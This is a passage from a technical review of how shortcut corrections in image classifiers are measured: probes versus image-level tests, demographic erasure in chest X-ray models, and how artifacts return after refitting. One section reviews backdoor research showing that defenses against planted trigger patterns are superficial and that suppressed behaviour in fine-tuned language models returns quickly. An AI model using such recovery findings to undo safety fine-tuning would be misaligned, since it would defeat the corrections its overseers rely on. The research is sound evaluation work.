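Encoding can still be a useful warning when the data and the task stay the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from one Boston hospital, varying the training method and settings. For each network, they measured how well its activations predicted a patient characteristic and how much its rate of missed disease differed between groups. The correlation between the two was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Encoding and unfairness also rose together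 in the result on the widened age gap. This doesn't show that encoding caused the gaps, because a training setting may change both. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with less encoding were often the fairest at hospitals they had not been trained on, which matters if a corrected network will be used at a new hospital.

### Removing a characteristic and refitting the head

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that introduced CAVs) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from the same Boston hospital. They took the activations of six foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that others reuse for new tasks. Four had been trained on ordinary photographs, one on biomedical images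 and one on NIH X-rays. For each model, they studied ten findings, such as effusion or an enlarged heart, and 24 patient characteristics: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 other diagnoses, such as heart failure.

They measured encoding with linear probes. For use, they took these steps:

1. Fit a linear head that predicts the finding from the frozen activations, and record its AUC.
2. Predict each activation from the characteristic by linear regression, and subtract the prediction. For a yes-or-no characteristic, this removes almost all of the difference between the two groups' means.
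3. Fit a new linear head to what remains, and record its AUC.
4. Take the drop in AUC as the measure of use.

| Characteristic | Encoding (AUC of a linear probe) | Average drop in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | < 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to decode but contributed almost nothing. Heart failure contributed the most, although it was harder to decode than sex. Age was well encoded and useful, with a drop of 0.012. The ranking of the 24 characteristics was almost the same in all six models.

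The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the hospital's records predicted the drop. Kim and colleagues measured this association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding among patients with the characteristic divided by the odds among those without it. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops, and encoding strength explained a further 0.6 percentage points.

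Part of this relationship comes from the procedure, because removing a characteristic also removes some of the information about a finding correlated with it, as it did with rulers and melanomas. Suppose a representation has only the coordinate a1 from the ruler example, which now encodes a finding and nothing else about the patient, with an AUC of 0.921 for that finding. Suppose also that half of the patients have heart failure, half have the finding, and heart failure doubles the odds of the finding. Making the average a1 equal for patients with and without heart failure lowers the AUC to 0.912. This drop of 0.009 is half the one that Kim and colleagues measured for heart failure, but no head could have used heart failure here, since a1 contains no information about it beyond what the finding provides. They call their measure associational for this kind of reason, and don't claim that the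 models rely on heart failure as such.

Their head also differs from the one an engineer would be judging, because they fit a new head before and after the removal. The drop therefore measures how much a characteristic helps a new linear head on this hospital's patients. A head trained elsewhere, on data where race predicted the finding, could give race a large weight, and the drop would not show it.

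The erasure removed only linear signal. Afterward, a nonlinear probe could still detect sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers repeated the test for five characteristics with an erasure method that also removes some nonlinear signal. The ranking stayed the same, with sex and race last, but their contribution was no longer quite zero.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether removing patient characteristics makes the predictions more equal across groups. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026. The differences in AUC between the sexes and between age groups did not change on average, and they would have detected a reduction of more than about 0.002. The AUC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before removing race and 0.070 after. Removing the two heart conditions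 widened it to 0.079.

That race gap is probably smaller than it looks, and part of what remained after removal may be noise. The difference between the highest and lowest of four noisy AUCs is above zero even when the true values are equal, and the averages for the four groups were between 0.752 and 0.767.

### Erasing age, sex and race with LEACE

In the preprint *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that erasure reduced some gaps. They trained heads on frozen activations for chest X-rays from Stanford (CheXpert) and the NIH. On the Stanford data, they used LEACE, the smallest edit that equalises the group means, to erase age, sex and race together. They then fitted new probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer, and trained new heads on the edited activations. The table gives the probes' AUCs before and after erasure for two of the foundation models.

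| Model | Characteristic | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| | Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| | Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| | Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| | Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

In RAD-DINO, LEACE removed most of the linear probe's advantage over chance in predicting sex, but almost none of the nonlinear probe's. Askari and Golnari suggest that the linear probe may have stayed above chance partly because they fitted LEACE to single X-rays but probed each patient's average activations.

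The fairness measure was underdiagnosis, the rate at which a head labels X-rays with disease as healthy. With nonlinear heads on BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients under 40 exceeded the rate for the largest age group by 0.167 before erasure and by 0.054 after it. On RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.101. Erasure also left less age information in BiomedCLIP than in RAD-DINO, with the nonlinear probe's AUC falling to 0.561 and 0.692 respectively. This would be expected if the heads still used the remaining age signal, but two models are too few to establish that they did.

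The improvement was uneven. BiomedCLIP underdiagnosed sick patients aged 80 or over slightly less than the reference group before erasure (by 0.027) and slightly more after it (by 0.035). The gap between Black and White patients halved, but its confidence interval included zero. Test AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The intervals come from only three random seeds.

Kim and colleagues removed age and saw no change in the gaps between age groups, while Askari and Golnari saw a large change. The studies used different patients and heads, and they also defined a gap differently. Suppose a head computes 2·a1 for a disease, subtracts 1 for every patient under 40, and labels a patient sick when the result is above zero. It misses 31% of sick patients under 40 and 16% of other sick patients. Subtracting the same number from everyone in an age group doesn't change their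 ranking, so the AUC within each group is 0.921 with or without the subtraction. Removing the age signal would close the gap in missed cases and leave the gap in AUC at zero. A correction that targets a group's average score should therefore be judged on error rates at the threshold doctors will use.

The preprint also examines a privacy risk, the membership inference attack, in which someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a patient's record was in its training data. Erasing the encoded demographics did not make the attack less successful. For nonlinear heads on RAD-DINO, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after, and for BiomedCLIP it was 0.698 and 0.700. The Stanford patients whose age, sex or race the model encoded most clearly were no more exposed than the others. The choice of head had a much larger effect. A linear head on RAD-DINO lowered the attack's AUC to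 0.694 and diagnosed about as well as the nonlinear one.

### When the characteristic is medically relevant

Unlike a ruler, age and sex can be valid reasons for a diagnosis, so a correction need not eliminate their use. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, trained networks to detect severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from X-rays alone. Doctors define this condition with thresholds that depend on age and sex. The networks' deeper layers still encoded age and sex more strongly than the thickness of the heart wall. Erasing age from such a network could remove information that the definition of the disease requires.

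Brown and colleagues allow for this by redefining a shortcut as an effect of a characteristic that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They leave it to the user to decide what is considerable. They suggest that any use of a characteristic with no known link to the disease may be a shortcut.

Petersen and colleagues argue more generally against requiring that the representation not encode these characteristics. If the activations have the same distribution in two groups, so do the predictions. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the network classifies the same share q of each group as sick, its error rate in each group is at least the difference between q and the true share. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, whatever q is. A perfect classifier would break the requirement because it would predict disease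 three times as often in the first group.

A weaker requirement is that the activations have the same distribution among the sick patients of both groups, and likewise among the healthy ones. This allows the groups to have different disease rates, and it makes their error rates equal. But it fails when the disease is more severe in one group. Suppose severity averages 2 among the sick patients of group A and 4 among those of group B, with the same spread. To match the distributions, the network has to shift group B down by 2, so a group B patient with severity 4 gets the same activations as a group A patient with severity 2. Two equally ill patients then receive different risk scores because of their group. The earlier layers also need to detect the group to make this shift, so the network would still be using the characteristic even though a probe at the chosen layer would be at chance.

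Pairs of photographs with and without a ruler would reveal this kind of use, but no such pairs exist for sex or race, so Petersen and colleagues recommend checking predictive performance across many patient groups. They add that distributions that match on one dataset may not match on another, so sex may be undetectable in a network's activations at one hospital but detectable at another with different patients.

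## Whether an artifact that is still encoded can return to use

A hospital rarely keeps a network exactly as it was on the day an engineer corrected it. It may refit the network on newer photographs, adapt it to a new camera, or reuse its activations for another diagnosis. If the representation still encodes the ruler, any of these changes could make the predictions depend on rulers again. This return of artifact use, or re-emergence, can happen in four ways:

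- Someone refits the head on data in which the artifact still predicts the label.
- Someone fine-tunes layers that the correction had kept frozen.
- Someone reuses the representation for another task.
- The correction applies only under a condition, and the condition fails to trigger it.

### Refitting the head on biased data

In the ruler example, the corrected head computes 2·a1 and gives a2, the coordinate that carries the ruler, a weight of zero. Suppose an engineer continues to train this head by gradient descent on new photographs. Let Y be 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a harmless lesion, and let p be the predicted probability of melanoma. The gradient of the average logistic loss with respect to the weight on a2 is

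−average of (Y − p)·a2

The corrected head is never completely certain, so Y − p averages 0.225 for melanomas and −0.225 for harmless lesions. Suppose that the two kinds of lesion are equally common in the new data, and that 90% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless lesions have rulers. Then a2 averages 3.6 for melanomas and 0.4 for harmless lesions, and the average of (Y − p)·a2 is

½ × 0.225 × 3.6 − ½ × 0.225 × 0.4 = 0.36

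The gradient is −0.36, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step raises the weight to 0.036, and a ruler then raises the logit by 0.14. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the weight settles at about 0.92, and a ruler raises the logit by 3.7, close to the 4 in the uncorrected network. Accuracy in the worst group falls from 84% to about 52%. But average accuracy on the biased data rises from 84% to 92%, so an engineer who watches only the average will think the refit went well.

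If rulers are equally common in both classes, a2 has the same average for both, so the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero if the engineer has erased the ruler's shift from a2, however biased the new data is.

The cancellation also requires Y − p to average zero over all the photographs. If only 10% of the new photographs show melanomas and half of each class have rulers, the gradient is +0.36, although rulers carry no information about the label. The weight on a2 becomes negative and stays negative until the constant in the head has adjusted to the lower rate of melanoma. An engineer who stops training early could end up with a head in which a ruler lowers the predicted probability of melanoma.

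How quickly the artifact returns depends on how far it moves the representation. If a ruler shifted a2 by 0.4 instead of 4, the gradient would be a tenth as large and each unit of weight would change the logit a tenth as much, so the ruler's effect after the first step would be a hundred times smaller. A probe would distinguish these two cases, with an AUC of 0.998 for a shift of 4 and 0.61 for a shift of 0.4. It would hardly distinguish a shift of 4 from a shift of 8, because both AUCs are close to 1, even though the ruler's effect would return four times as fast with the larger shift.

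New data without any rulers may leave the head's response to rulers unchanged. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, point out that each training example changes a linear classifier's weights only along the direction of that example's features. If nothing in the new data varies along the artifact's direction, fine-tuning preserves the classifier's weight there, whether that weight is zero or was left behind by an incomplete correction.

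### Training the earlier layers again

Once someone unfreezes the layers that RR-ClArC kept frozen, the ruler can reach the output by another path.

If the engineer leaves the corrected head, 2·a1, unchanged and trains the layer below it on the same biased data, that layer can add some of the ruler's signal to the first coordinate. The coordinate then becomes a1 + c·a2, where c starts at zero. The head multiplies this coordinate by 2, so the gradient for c is −0.72. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, c is 0.072 and a ruler raises the logit by 0.58, four times as much as after one step on the head. The head's weight on a2 would still be zero, so comparing the logits of image pairs would reveal the change, but inspecting the head would not.

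In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), Lee, Jung and Moon measured how later biased training affects an unbiased network. They trained networks on two tasks in sequence, each with ten classes of small photographs. In the first task, colour and greyscale images were equally common in every class. In the second, half the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale. They then switched test images between colour and greyscale and counted how many correct predictions became wrong.

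After the biased second task, the networks were more sensitive to colour on the first task. The effect was largest with ordinary fine-tuning and smallest when Lee and colleagues froze the parameters after the first task. They found the same pattern on faces from CelebA, where gender was the artifact. On ImageNet photographs with watermarks, the bias of the second task made almost no difference to the first task. They attribute this to the networks' general tendency to predict the newest classes.

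These networks had never been corrected, because they had nothing to correct after the first task. The experiment therefore shows that biased fine-tuning can introduce artifact use, but not that artifact use returns faster in networks that once depended on the artifact and were corrected. Lee and colleagues then retrained the last layer on a small, balanced set of stored images after the final task. This always reduced the bias, with at most a slight loss of accuracy. A hospital that relies on last-layer retraining would need to repeat it after each update.

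### Reusing the representation for another task

Salman and colleagues tested reuse by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and adapted it to other image datasets that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test image still changed many predictions when they retrained only the last layer and, to a lesser extent, when they fine-tuned the whole network. How often the square had appeared in the ImageNet photographs did not predict how strongly it affected predictions after adaptation.

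They then put the square on images of every class in the new dataset, so that it no longer predicted the class. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the dependence, but retraining only the last layer left some of it. The frozen features probably mix the square with information the new task needs, as in the earlier example where a ruler also shifted a1 and a head fitted to balanced data still used the ruler a little.

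Artifacts that occur naturally behaved similarly. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs where people appeared with dogs but never with cats. After they fine-tuned it on photographs without people, adding people to the scene still affected its predictions. They also adapted an ordinary ImageNet network, which associates a round yellow shape with tennis balls, to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class. Its predictions were still sensitive to such a shape, while those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights were not. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the sensitivity came from the earlier training.

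In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that inherited bias is common but far from inevitable. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify gender, so that gender would be highly decodable, and three others to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs for 11 new tasks, such as detecting earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. The network that had learned gender was more biased than all three others on four tasks, and no more biased on the other seven.

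The inherited bias tended to be larger when gender strongly predicted the new label and when the new label was hard to see. It also shrank with more data. The choice of starting network stopped mattering at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Changing the fine-tuning data reduced the bias without changing the pretrained network. In one experiment, 20% of the photographs with eye bags showed women, and the fine-tuned network had a gap in false positives of 0.46. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27 and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. When the researchers reweighted the existing photographs to match these shares instead of collecting new ones, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.34 and then to 0.17.

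Salman et al. and Wang and Russakovsky agree that full fine-tuning on suitable data can overwrite an inherited dependence. The main difference is that Wang and Russakovsky did not test frozen features. An engineer who plans to reuse a frozen representation therefore has more reason to worry about an encoded artifact than one who will fine-tune the whole network.

### A correction that does not trigger

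When R-ClArC's condition doesn't hold, Bareeva and colleagues' formula passes the activations to the original head unchanged, so the artifact has its full original effect.

In the ruler example, a detector that flags a photograph when a2 is above 2 misses about 2% of rulers. If the hospital switches to a paler ruler that moves a2 by 2 instead of 4, the detector misses half of the rulers. The photographs it misses have an average a2 of 1.2, so the ruler raises their logit by about 1.2 compared with a typical photograph without a ruler. The artifact influences the diagnosis again, even though no weights have changed.

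P-ClArC has no condition that can fail, but it also depends on a step that the engineer inserted into the network. If someone converts the network to another file format and leaves that step out, the head is uncorrected again and a ruler raises the logit by 4. Running a few image pairs after every conversion would catch this.

### A test for relearning

An engineer can test how easily an artifact returns by trying to bring it back:

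1. Prepare the corrected network and a control with the same architecture and starting weights. Train the control on data where the artifact does not predict the label, so that it never learns to use it.
2. Check with image pairs that the artifact has little effect on either network's output.
3. Train both on the original biased data, with the same images, learning rate and order. Do this once with only the head free to change and once with every layer free.
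4. After every few steps, measure the average change in the logit when the artifact appears, divided by the standard deviation of the logit on images without it.
5. Record how many steps, and how many different training images, each network needs to regain half of the uncorrected network's effect. Repeat with several random seeds.

If the corrected network takes 50 training steps to relearn the artifact and the control takes 500 to learn it, the correction has left something behind that speeds up relearning. If both take 500, the corrected network is no more vulnerable than one that never used the artifact, even if a probe detects the artifact in both.

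The control is essential because almost any network will eventually learn an artifact if it helps predict the training labels. When only the head is retrained, the endpoint is partly known in advance, because logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights has a single best solution. A linear head trained to convergence on the same frozen representation therefore ends up the same whether it starts from the corrected or the uncorrected weights. For RR-ClArC on a ResNet-18 or for last-layer retraining, the engineer learns something new only from the speed of relearning and the comparison with the control's representation.

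### Evidence from relearning experiments

No published experiment appears to run this test on an image classifier corrected with a ClArC method or last-layer retraining. The closest evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are artifacts planted by an attacker. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

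Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took image classifiers in which several published correction methods had nearly eliminated the response to the pattern. They trained each one for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the pattern and the attacker's label. The response recovered quickly whichever method had been used, and the average recovery was about 82% for a method that prunes neurons and 85% for one that fine-tunes the network.

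Two comparison networks kept a low response after the same training. One had never seen the pattern. The other had learned it, but Min and colleagues had corrected it by fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that carried the real pattern. An artifact can therefore leave traces that speed up relearning, and a correction that trains on correctly labeled images of the artifact can avoid leaving them. Ruler corrections resemble this when they paste rulers onto harmless lesions and train the whole network. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the real pattern had also moved the weights further from those of the original network, and they proposed a training method that does so deliberately.

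A planted pattern is easier to learn than most natural artifacts because it looks the same in every image and predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly. The size of the recovery may therefore differ for rulers, but the same experimental design applies to them.

Experiments on language models show a similar result and make it easier to see how quickly the behavior returns. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose original training data contained no twists. With one version of the fine-tuning, both the fine-tuned model and the control wrote twists in 12% of their stories before retraining.

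| Training steps | Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. Jain and colleagues also trained models to count letters, fine-tuned them to count a different letter, and found that removing 5 to 15 neurons sometimes restored the original ability. They describe such fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around an ability that remains intact. A head that sets the weight on a2 to zero is an especially simple wrapper. But neither experiment involved an image classifier or the correction of a shortcut, and writing twists is a more complex ability than detecting a ruler.

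Other relearning results are less consistent. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a class of images with generators retrained without that class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned generator produced fewer of the forgotten digits than the retrained control after 50 steps of relearning on 20 examples. Results on other datasets differed sharply, and each came from a single run. The paper concludes that a model's behaviour right after unlearning does not predict its resistance to relearning.

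*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that several existing methods of fine-tuning on a few examples failed to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers, although images of those classes still formed clusters in the representation. The paper also presents a method that exploits these clusters, and warns that the earlier failures don't imply that a model is safe. An engineer whose relearning test doesn't bring the artifact back should therefore try more than one learning rate and more than one way of refitting the head before trusting the result.

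*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) studies a case closer to shortcuts. In one experiment, a ResNet-56 was trained on images that included photographs of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders. Several algorithms were then used to try to remove the influence of the bordered images. Most of the resulting networks kept features close to those of the original network. The paper also measures how far a network's features are from those of one retrained without the deleted images, and finds that this distance predicts how differently the two behave after partial relearning. That comparison concerns accuracy on the deleted images, not the effect of adding a border to a new image.

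Lu and Ji test whether a shortcut could return without any training. Their Association Restoration Test estimates the directions that link the artifact to the label within each class, amplifies what remains along them, and passes the modified features to the network's own classifier. They ran it on their corrected networks and on skin photographs with timestamps, and found that it measures something different from both accuracy and probes.

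The ruler example suggests why. If a correction leaves a weight of 0.1 on a2, a ruler raises the logit by only 0.4, but amplifying its signal tenfold restores the original increase of 4. If the weight is exactly zero, amplification has no effect, although refitting on biased data would still make the network use the ruler again. Amplification shows how much the current head still depends on an artifact, but a relearning test is needed to find out what a new head could learn.

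### Why decodability alone may say little about the risk

The main argument against worrying about an encoded artifact is that almost any visible feature can be decoded, even from networks that never used it. Experiments in which networks forget a whole class of images support this. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one class from image classifiers and then fitted new linear probes to the last layer before the output. The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

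| Network | CIFAR-10, network's own output | CIFAR-10, new probe | CIFAR-100, network's own output | CIFAR-100, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuned with random labels for the forgotten class | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 79.0 |
| Fine-tuned to raise the loss on the forgotten class | 0 | 67.1 | 0 | 67.2 |
| Retrained without the forgotten class | 0 | 77.4 | 0 | 85.2 |

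Gao and colleagues emphasise the second row, where networks that never predict the forgotten class still represent it almost as clearly as before. They conclude that what changed in these networks is mostly how the classifier uses the features. The last row weakens any general claim that a successful probe detects something left over from training on the class. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the network that had never seen the class than on the original network or either of the unlearned ones. On CIFAR-10, the probe reached 77.4% on the network that had never seen the class, so only about 15 of the 92.5 points in the second row can count as evidence of incomplete forgetting.

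The matching comparison for a ruler probe is a network trained on balanced data. Even a large gap in AUC between that network and the corrected one would not show how quickly the corrected one starts using the artifact again.

Gao and colleagues also reject relearning time as a measure, because networks regain performance on forgotten data so easily. This is a good objection to relearning times reported alone. A comparison with a control answers it by showing how easily a network that had never learned the artifact would learn it.

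The case for ignoring decodability is strongest when the network will stay fixed and its correction does not depend on a trigger, because no later training can give a2 a new weight. It is also fairly strong when someone will fine-tune the whole network on data where the artifact no longer predicts the label, given the results of Salman and colleagues. It is weakest when a hospital will refit a head on a few hundred of its own photographs, because the gradient is 0.36 for any head that starts at 2·a1 and is trained on data with rulers in 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions. Counting the rulers in each class before the refit takes little time and would warn the hospital that the weight could grow.

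## Choosing the measurement that decides whether a correction passes

Before measuring anything, the engineer should write down what the correction is meant to guarantee. A hospital that will use a corrected network unchanged needs different evidence from one that will refit it on new photographs every year.

### Matching the measurement to the claim

| Claim | What decides it | What to report with it |
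|---|---|---|
| "This frozen classifier no longer relies on the artifact" | Change in the output when the artifact is added to the image | The effect of a similar edit without the artifact |
| "This representation can be reused or trained further" | The same change, plus a relearning test against a control network | Probe AUC at the layer that others will reuse |
| "No one can recover this attribute" | AUC of strong probes, linear and nonlinear, within each class | Which probes failed, and on what data |

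A correction can make a classifier safe to use as it is without making its representation safe to reuse. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) measured this gap in *BiasFlow*, using CelebA with blond hair as the label and gender as the artifact. They froze each trained ResNet-18 and fitted a new linear head to the original biased data. In a separate test, they trained the whole network on that data for 30 more epochs, using ordinary training. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on the distance between the average activations of men and women with the same hair label.

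The table gives worst-group accuracy with the network's own head, with the new head, and after the extra training. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe for gender, and always guessing "woman" would score about 61%. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Own head | New head on biased data | After 30 more epochs | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 93.2 |
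| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO with the penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 72.2 |
| Last-layer retraining with the penalty | 81.9 | 44.4 | 63.5 | 67.5 |

Group DRO doubled worst-group accuracy, but a new biased head trained on its representation did no better than one trained on an ordinary network's. The penalty raised the new head's accuracy to 64.1%, but this advantage almost disappeared once all layers were trainable again.

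Probe accuracy didn't predict which network would hold up. The network in the last row, where gender was hardest to decode, did poorly with a new head and then kept the most accuracy after further training. That 63.5% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three seeds. Deng and colleagues also had no control trained on balanced data, so their results can't show how much accuracy a network that had never used gender would have lost. A claim about reuse therefore needs a relearning test that copies the planned kind of reuse.

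The claim that no one can recover an attribute matters mostly when an organisation releases activations without the images, for example activations from X-rays that should not reveal a patient's sex. One failed probe is weak evidence for that claim. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to RAD-DINO, a nonlinear probe could still detect sex almost perfectly.

### Judging by function, by invariance or by both

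Some researchers judge a correction by whether the artifact still changes the network's output. The best argument for this is that only the output affects the patient. Requiring that a probe can't decode the artifact would also reject networks that never used it, since probes often succeed on those too. Glocker and colleagues take this position on the encoding of sex in chest X-ray networks.

A test of function covers only one head and the images chosen for the test. Group DRO's classifier does well at 86.3%, but a hospital couldn't tell from that figure that the score would be 40.7% after refitting the head.

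The invariance criterion requires the representation to have the same distribution with and without the artifact. If the two distributions match, no head trained on the representation can use the artifact, whatever the task. The criterion doesn't require anyone to predict later uses or make pairs of images, which is an advantage for sex and age, where such pairs don't exist.

No finite set of probes can confirm that two distributions match, and forcing them to match removes other information. Adding Deng and colleagues' gender penalty to group DRO cut the accuracy of a linear probe for lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8% and of one for heavy makeup from 85.5% to 70.2%. A probe for a core feature could lose as much accuracy if that feature correlates with the artifact as closely as lipstick does with gender. Matching the distributions at one layer also doesn't limit what earlier layers learn in later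 training, since the artifact is still in the images.

Requiring a correction to pass tests of both use and encoding protects against a failure of either test. A clumsy edit can miss use and a weak probe can miss encoding, but both are less likely to fail on the same network. This requirement suits a foundation model that many groups will reuse in ways its developers can't list. However, it rejects every network that an invariance test alone would reject, including those that never relied on the artifact. It also gives engineers an incentive to choose a weak probe, because that is the easiest way to pass.

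When a classifier's task is known, a correction should be judged by whether the classifier still uses the artifact, with a relearning test added if anyone plans to train it further. A correction should fail because the network still encodes the artifact only if it was meant to make the artifact unrecoverable, or if nobody knows what the representation will be used for.

### When the measurements conflict

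If the output barely changes when activations move along the CAV, but predictions still change when the engineer adds a ruler to the photograph, the ruler is probably acting through another direction. The image-level result then decides whether the correction passes, because it tests what will happen in use, when doctors' photographs contain rulers. Splitting the displacement δ, as described earlier, shows what the next correction should target.

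But first the engineer has to rule out the edit itself as the cause of a changed prediction. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, test how much ship classifiers depend on the hull by replacing it with the hull of a different type of ship. As a control, they insert a hull from another ship of the same type, which leaves similar seams but doesn't change the kind of hull. The control's effect was large enough that they had to subtract it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the same idea to X-rays, using generated copies that show a different view. The share of predictions these copies changed rose with the bias built into the training data, while the effect of ordinary random edits stayed flat.

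The opposite conflict, a strong response along the CAV but no image-level effect, probably arises because the CAV includes part of a core feature or because the pasted ruler is too faint to test anything. Running the same edit on the uncorrected network distinguishes these causes. If that network doesn't respond either, the null result isn't evidence that the correction worked.

Worst-group accuracy can also disagree with the image-level effect. Mohammad and Younis note that accuracy on the hard group can rise through better calibration or memorisation while reliance on the artifact stays the same. When they planted shortcuts on purpose, the two measures usually agreed, with a correlation of −0.94 across 45 configurations between worst-group accuracy and the share of predictions that changed when the hull was swapped. On ordinary ship photographs, the debiasing methods they could test did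 not detectably reduce the hull's share of the classifier's sensitivity. When the two measures disagree about reliance, the image-level effect should decide whether the correction passes.

If a probe is at chance but the ruler still changes predictions, the probe is too weak, and the image-level result stands.

### Counting detectors

An engineer might try to settle conflicting results by running many detectors and counting how many flag a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detectors that work on representations, including probes, clustering methods and comparisons between patient groups.

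| Data | Attribute | Detectors that flagged it | Without the three that always flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford X-rays, 7 networks | Sex | 6–8 of 13 | 3–5 of 10 |
| Stanford X-rays, 7 networks | Age and race | 6–7 of 13 | 3–4 of 10 |
| Boston X-rays, 4 networks | Sex | 5–6 of 13 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Boston X-rays, 4 networks | Age and race | 5 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA faces, 1 network | Three labels linked to gender | 10 of 13 | 7 of 10 |

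The last column leaves out three detectors that flagged a shortcut in every synthetic dataset that contained none. Twelve of the detectors could run on synthetic data, and requiring at least seven of them to agree gave no false positives. Since those three always flag a shortcut, this amounts to requiring four of the other nine. The rule missed groups that differed by 0.2 standard deviations in the affected coordinates but caught differences of 0.5 or more.

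The X-ray counts are less informative than their apparent moderate agreement suggests. Across the seven networks and three attributes in the Stanford data, six detectors flagged every case and five flagged none. Only the linear probe and one fairness measure gave results that varied between cases. In one network on the Boston data, a probe identified sex almost perfectly (F1 of 0.990), yet seven of the 13 detectors flagged nothing.

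The probes never flagged race on X-rays. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race nonlinearly. But Kim and colleagues' linear probes detected race in X-rays from the same Boston hospital, so the threshold for flagging it may instead have been too high.

None of this directly shows whether a network uses an artifact. The 13 detectors don't run the classifier that a hospital would deploy, and Cajas and colleagues state that detecting an attribute does not imply that a model relies on it. A vote among the detectors can be a reason to examine a representation more closely, but it can't override the result of an image-level test.

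### Setting the pass mark

Before seeing any results, the engineer should choose the largest tolerable effect based on its consequences. In the ruler example, suppose the hospital accepts a ruler changing up to 2% of diagnoses. The corrected logit is 2·a1, which has a standard deviation of 2 around +2 for melanomas and −2 for harmless lesions. Near the threshold of zero, each unit of logit contains about 12.1% of photographs. A ruler that shifts every logit by 0.165 therefore changes about 0.165 × 12.1% = 2% of diagnoses, so the tolerated effect is ±0.165.

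An *equivalence test* then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the effect lies inside that range. Askari and Golnari used one to test the link between demographic encoding and privacy risk. They required the 95% interval for each correlation to lie within ±0.1, which is slightly stricter than using the usual 90% interval. All 72 correlations on the Stanford data passed. On the NIH data, six of 28 failed, including a correlation of −0.088 whose interval extends past −0.1.

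An ordinary significance test checks whether the effect differs from zero, and a small study will often fail to find a difference. Suppose an engineer tests 20 image pairs, and the ruler raises the logit by 0.15 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38. The effect is not significant, but the interval includes effects more than twice the tolerated size, so the correction has not passed. With that much variation, the correction would need about 40 pairs to pass even if the observed average were exactly zero.

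A correction shouldn't pass just because it improves the network. In an experiment from *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image classifier had learned to respond to a small patch, and adding the patch changed 33.5% of its predictions. Training on counterexamples reduced this to about 10.1%, a statistically significant drop, but the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in a comparable network that had never learned the shortcut.

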